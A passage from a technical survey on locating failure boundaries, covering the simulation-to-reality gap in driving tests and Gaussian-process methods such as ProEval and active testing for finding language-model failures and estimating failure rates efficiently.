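Even a complete map of the failure boundary describes only the simulator. If the braking simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.77 on a road where the real value is 0.7, it places the boundary at 24.0 m/s instead of 23.0 m/s. An algorithm can locate the simulated boundary to within a millimetre per second and still be off by about 1 m/s on the real road.

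Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two consequences of such errors. A simulator that is too forgiving creates false confidence, as in the braking example. One that is too harsh creates false alarms, so engineers look for defects that don't exist. The paper cites evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system.

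Their review covers 235 studies that measure or reduce this gap. Most compare sensor data or what the vehicle perceives (107 studies) or how it drives (96), rather than the outcome of a test. Collisions and other safety outcomes appear in 34, and only eight report how often tests pass or how often the automated system disengages. Realistic camera images are useful, but they don't show that a vehicle that passes a test in the simulator would also pass it on the road.

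The simulated boundary can also make physical testing more efficient by showing where a small simulator error would change the result. In the braking example, the simulator and the real car disagree only between 23.0 and 24.0 m/s. About 2.5% of random checks between 0 and 40 m/s would reveal this disagreement, compared with about a third of those between 22 and 25 m/s.

Safety limits such checks. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the tested approaches that are safe to fly, then comparing the detector's real and simulated results. But the simulator is useful partly because it can test approaches too dangerous to fly, and those results can't be compared with real flights. Road tests near a failure boundary are also risky. One compromise is to use small physical cars, which Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) combine with learned models of the vehicle in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop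 Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* to save space and money. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from scaled-down vehicles don't automatically apply to full-size ones.

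## Generative AI models

A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs. Braking tests can be compared directly by speed and friction, but a language model's prompts are strings of words, so the tester first has to turn each one into numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 pieces, and the text alone doesn't show which ones a model will handle similarly.

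### What nearness means for a prompt

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, returns 3,072 numbers. OpenAI trained it on other data, so it is fixed before the first test, unlike an embedding learned from the tested system's results. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) stress that prompts are discrete, and that calling a model's behaviour continuous or smooth makes sense only after choosing how to convert prompts into numbers.

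The choice of embedding also determines where the failure boundary lies. Suppose a model solves a short maths problem about apples but fails two long ones, one about apples and one about trains. An embedding that reflects topic places the two apple problems side by side, so the boundary runs between them. An embedding that reflects the number of reasoning steps places the two long problems together, well away from the short one. The same prompts fail in both cases, but the second boundary would probably take far fewer tests to find.

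Having 3,072 coordinates is less of a problem than having 3,072 independent inputs. Many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1, so two texts are never more than 2 apart, whereas the typical distance between random points in a cube grows with the number of inputs. Whether texts with similar embeddings have similar scores matters more than the number of coordinates. Changing one number in a maths problem usually leaves its embedding almost unchanged, but it can cause a model that answered correctly to fail.

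Most points in the embedding space correspond to no text, so a tester has to choose from a pool of existing questions or have another language model write new ones, rather than run the model at the most informative point.

### A prior learned from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, uses a Gaussian process (GP) to find a model's failures and, separately, to estimate how often the model fails on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It scores each answer 1 if the tested model fails and 0 if it succeeds, and treats these labels as noisy measurements of a continuous score, which keeps the GP formulas exact.

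By the time someone tests a new model, many older models have usually answered the same questions. ProEval takes its prior from their results. The prior mean for a question is the share of the $N$ earlier models that failed it, $\hat u_j$, and the covariance between questions $j$ and $k$ is

$$\hat k(x_j, x_k) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij} - \hat u_j)(y_{ik} - \hat u_k),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on question $j$. Huang and colleagues call the scaled deviations $y_{ij} - \hat u_j$ the question's score features. Two questions are close if the same models failed both, whatever their wording.

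In an example with four earlier models, two failed questions 1 and 2, the other two failed question 3, and none failed question 4. The prior means are 0.5 for the first three questions and 0 for the last. If a new model fails question 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the GP's prediction rises to 0.985 for question 2 and drops to 0.015 for question 3. The prediction for question 4 stays at 0 with no uncertainty, because a question on which all earlier models had the same result has zero variance and zero covariance with the other questions.

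A few tests can be enough because, with 15 earlier models, every prediction for the whole benchmark is the average profile plus a combination of at most 14 independent patterns, however many questions there are. But if a new model fails a question that every earlier model passed, score features give the GP no basis for predicting that failure or choosing to test for it.

Benchmark compression, surveyed in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), reduces a benchmark to a smaller set of questions. When it uses older results to choose them, it also relies on similarities between models. Huang and colleagues object that a fixed subset misses failures specific to the new model. ProEval can adapt its choice of questions to the new model, but it shares part of this weakness when it uses score features.

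When no model has answered the questions before, ProEval relies on text embeddings. The raw version feeds the embeddings directly into a Matérn kernel. The tuned version first passes them through a small neural network trained on earlier results to give questions with similar outcomes similar features.

### Finding failures in a benchmark

To look for failures, ProEval tests the question with the largest value of

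$$\mathbb{1}\{\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \geq h\}\;\sigma^2(x).$$

The indicator limits the search to questions the model will probably fail. With $\beta = 0$, it allows questions with at least a 50% predicted chance of failure, and a negative $\beta$ raises that threshold. The rule then picks the most uncertain of these questions, which keeps it from testing near-copies of a known failure.

Adding a fourth candidate to the earlier example with A, B and C shows how this differs from mapping. The GP predicts failure at the original three, so ProEval's rule with $\beta = 0$ and the straddle rule both pick B, which has the largest standard deviation. The fourth candidate has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives it a 46% chance of failing. The straddle rule would test it first, but ProEval's rule excludes it because it is slightly more likely to pass than fail.

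Huang and colleagues ran this search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 100 tests per run. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems. With raw embeddings, the model failed on 48.0% of the chosen StrategyQA questions, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K the figures were 30.0% and 7.0%. The first failure came after three or four tests on average, compared with nine to twelve when questions were chosen at random.

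The failures were somewhat less varied. The team's diversity score, which can't exceed 0.75 as they calculate it, combines how evenly the failures cover different topics with how widely their embeddings spread. It fell from 0.59 with random choice to 0.54 on StrategyQA and 0.55 on GSM8K. The failures covered the topics slightly more evenly, but their embeddings were closer together. That seems a small loss of variety for about three to four times as many failures.

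This part of the experiment compared the GP only with random choice. Simply testing the questions that earlier models failed most often would also have beaten random choice, perhaps by a wide margin. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the GP adds to the earlier models' results.

### Writing new questions

A pool contains only failures that somebody has already written down. To find others, ProEval picks a few probable failures from the pool and gives them as examples to another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which writes a new question with a similar pattern of reasoning. Another version also assigns a topic to each new question. It favours topics that have produced many failures but includes neglected ones, so that the generator doesn't keep rewriting the same problem.

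The table shows the results with raw embeddings.

| Source of the questions | StrategyQA: failures | Diversity | GSM8K: failures | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, chosen by the GP | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Generator alone | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generator, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generator, examples chosen by the GP | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
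| Generator, GP examples and assigned topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Choosing the examples with the GP instead of at random nearly doubled the failure rate on StrategyQA and more than quadrupled it on GSM8K. Assigning topics had mixed results, and on StrategyQA it yielded fewer failures than running the generator without guidance.

That was the only such reversal in 30 comparisons, which covered five target models, three guided methods and both kinds of question. Against GPT-5, for example, a topic-guided version with tuned embeddings found failures on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% without guidance. The unguided rate of 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash also looks unusually high, since the same method reached only 20.5% against Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model.

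Some of these may not be real failures, because the generator also supplies the reference answer, and a wrong reference can cause a correct answer to be counted as a failure. Four members of the team solved 80 generated questions themselves and found that the generator, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered 72 (90%) correctly. On five of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer as the generator, so the experiment would have recorded a pass. It gave a different wrong answer on two and the right answer with flawed reasoning on one. The team concludes that the reported failure rates are lower bounds.

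Eight questions are little evidence for that, and a question can itself be defective. Huang and colleagues give five maths problems as examples of failures their method found, but four have no sensible answer. One asks how many jelly beans go into each bowl when someone splits 85 equally between two bowls. Another describes a contestant who answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which means 11.25 right answers. A third makes a boy both 25.5 and 13.3 years old, and a fourth omits the size of the four squares whose area the solver must subtract.

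More complicated problems are probably harder to write correctly, so guiding generation towards hard questions may also increase the share of defective ones. This weakens the comparison for generated maths problems. The results for the pool are more reliable because its questions and reference answers come from established benchmarks.

### How much of the failure region this covers

Finding more failures per test falls far short of mapping the boundary, even within a pool. If about 17% of the 1,603 StrategyQA questions fail, the pool contains roughly 280 failures, and the 48 found are about a sixth of them. The GP's predictions for the remaining questions would complete the map, but Huang and colleagues don't report an F1 score or any other measure of how accurate those predictions are. They say they aim to map the entire failure region, but their rule avoids the safe side of the boundary,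 where a mapping method would run some of its tests.

Outside the pool, there is no agreed set of inputs over which to judge a map. Questions written to resemble known failures aren't a sample of what users ask, so a failure rate of 40% on them measures how well the search works, not how often users would encounter a failure. Red teamers, who search for prompts that lead to unsafe answers, have used GPs and maps of prompt properties for similar purposes. The map by Munshi and colleagues, for instance, covers only two hand-chosen properties rather than all possible prompts.

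### Estimating how often a model fails

To estimate a failure rate, ProEval averages the GP's predictions over every question in the benchmark, a technique called Bayesian quadrature. It tests the question that will most reduce the variance of this average. Because this rule uses only variances, the tester can choose a whole batch in advance.

The team tried this with 16 language models on nine benchmarks, which cover maths, law, general reasoning, questions about images and safety ratings. The next table shows the average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash over the nine benchmarks when it was tested on 1% of each benchmark's questions (between 7 and 20). The errors are in percentage points.

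| Basis of the estimate | Random questions | Questions chosen by the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures among the tests, no GP | 6.7 | – |
| GP with raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| GP with tuned embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| GP with score features | 2.7 | 1.5 |

ProEval was more accurate than random sampling on all nine benchmarks when it used score features and chose questions actively. Most of the improvement came from the other models' results, since most of it remained when questions were chosen at random. With embeddings, letting the GP choose the questions didn't help on average, though one benchmark accounts for most of the increase in error with tuned embeddings.

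Embeddings were much better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. In estimating failure frequency, raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks, and tuned embeddings did worse on five. Finding failures only requires the GP to identify some questions with a higher-than-average chance of failure, while estimating their frequency requires predictions that are about right overall, including for questions unlike any tested one.

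The results for single benchmarks depend a good deal on luck, because the active method always chooses the same questions and so gives only one estimate per benchmark. In the variant for benchmarks that no model has answered before, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine, even though the GP had less information.

The claim that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples also comes from tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using four benchmarks. It compares how many samples each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point of the true value. ProEval often needed only one or two. However, the measure doesn't require the estimate to stay that close, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate has reached it. The count also excludes the earlier evaluations. For 15 models and 1,500 questions, these require 22,500 answers, which may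 already exist for a public benchmark but not for a company's own new test set.

The prior can also be badly wrong for a model that differs from its predecessors. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the estimate from score features was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 6 for random sampling. In an experiment with priors based on only two earlier models, an unsuitable pair increased the error up to 100-fold.

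As a safeguard, ProEval groups models by how they performed on other benchmarks, builds the prior from the target's own group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three other models. It gave no estimate in 17 of 78 trials, and its average error in the other 61 was 2.7 points. Using all the earlier models gave an estimate in every trial, with an average error of 2.8 points. The median error was slightly lower with the safeguard (1.1 points instead of 1.3), so grouping seems to help a little in typical cases.

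### Which embedding to use

Huang and colleagues compared four embedding models by using each to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on StrategyQA from 50 tests. The two models with 3,072 dimensions had errors of 4.3 and 6.5 points, the one with 1,536 had 8.3, and the one with 384 had 9.0. The team sees a trend towards lower errors with more dimensions, but the gap between the two 3,072-dimensional models is nearly as large as the gap between the worse of them and the 384-dimensional model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of dimension from the quality of the embedding, because the models differ in much more than dimension. Shortening one embedding to several lengths and repeating the experiment on many benchmarks would come closer to establishing a scaling law.

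The GP may not have used all those coordinates. In one experiment, the team compressed the embeddings to 16 coordinates with principal component analysis. The errors for raw embeddings in that experiment are identical to those in the main comparison, so the main comparison probably used the same compression. Principal component analysis ignores the scores, so it may have dropped directions that matter for difficulty.

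Adding an embedding of the model's written reasoning to the question's embedding lowered the error on six of seven benchmarks. However, the tester has to run the model on every question to get the reasoning, so this saves only on grading the answers. Grading can cost more than running the model when it requires human experts.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) is an older approach to the same estimation problem that needs no results from other models. It uses a surrogate to predict how badly the model will do on each unlabelled input, draws inputs at random with probabilities proportional to these predictions, and weights the results as in importance sampling. The estimate is correct on average even if the surrogate is poor. In one example, the surrogate is a GP refitted after every label.

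Suppose a surrogate predicts a 40% chance of failure on each of 100 hard questions and a 1% chance on each of 900 easy ones. Active testing would draw about 82% of its tests from the hard questions. With 100 tests, each failure on a hard question adds about 0.12 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, and each failure on an easy question adds about 4.9. If the surrogate's predictions are right, the estimate is much more precise than one from random sampling. If some of the supposedly easy questions are hard, the estimate is still correct on average but varies widely between runs.

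Refitting the surrogate after every label takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, therefore use a smaller language model as the surrogate, give it a few labelled examples, and do not update it afterwards. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. On text classification tasks, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 47% more labels to match it.

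The method failed on one set of film reviews because of wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model did worst, 75% were mislabelled. A wrong label looks like a failure on an easy question, so the method gives it a large weight. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem.

Longer, freely written answers are harder to handle. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted this weighting method to such answers in two ways, but neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which magnify every disagreement between the surrogate and the tested model. ProEval's four active testing baselines also did no better than random sampling on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with average errors of 7.1 to 8.1 points, compared with 6.7 for random sampling.

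Liu and colleagues use the surrogate more cautiously. A small model answers every question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much the meanings of its answers vary. They draw questions at random within each group and take more from groups where they expect results to vary most. This can't produce extreme weights, and the estimate stays correct on average. The method saved 15% to 28% of the labels, including in a test on GPT-5.4. On one benchmark, they calculated that an ideal division of the questions among the same groups would have cut the squared error by 17%, compared with 16% for their method.

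ProEval saves a factor of 8 to 65, far more than a quarter, but it has much more information because it uses other models' scores on exactly the same questions. It also lacks the protection against a bad surrogate. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but only if the new model's scores come from the same GP as those of the earlier models. Their limit on the error is useful only with far more earlier models than questions. With 15 earlier models, 1,500 questions and ten tests, the limit is more than 700 at 95% confidence, although a failure rate can't exceed 1.

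It may be possible to keep most of the information without the bias. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) starts with a prediction of the loss on every input in the pool, made with little compute. For each tested input, the method subtracts from the measured loss the difference between that input's prediction and the average prediction, then weights the result. These differences add up to zero over the whole pool, so subtracting them removes the variation that the predictions explain without biasing the estimate. If the corrections have a correlation of $\rho$ with the original estimate, the variance can fall to $1 - \rho^2$ of its former value. At a correlation of 0.9 that is 19%, equivalent to about five times as many random tests, but at 0.5 it is still 75%. The paper tests the method on tabular data and images. Earlier models' scores could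 presumably serve as the predictions for a language model, and a misleading prior would then make the estimate less precise without biasing it.
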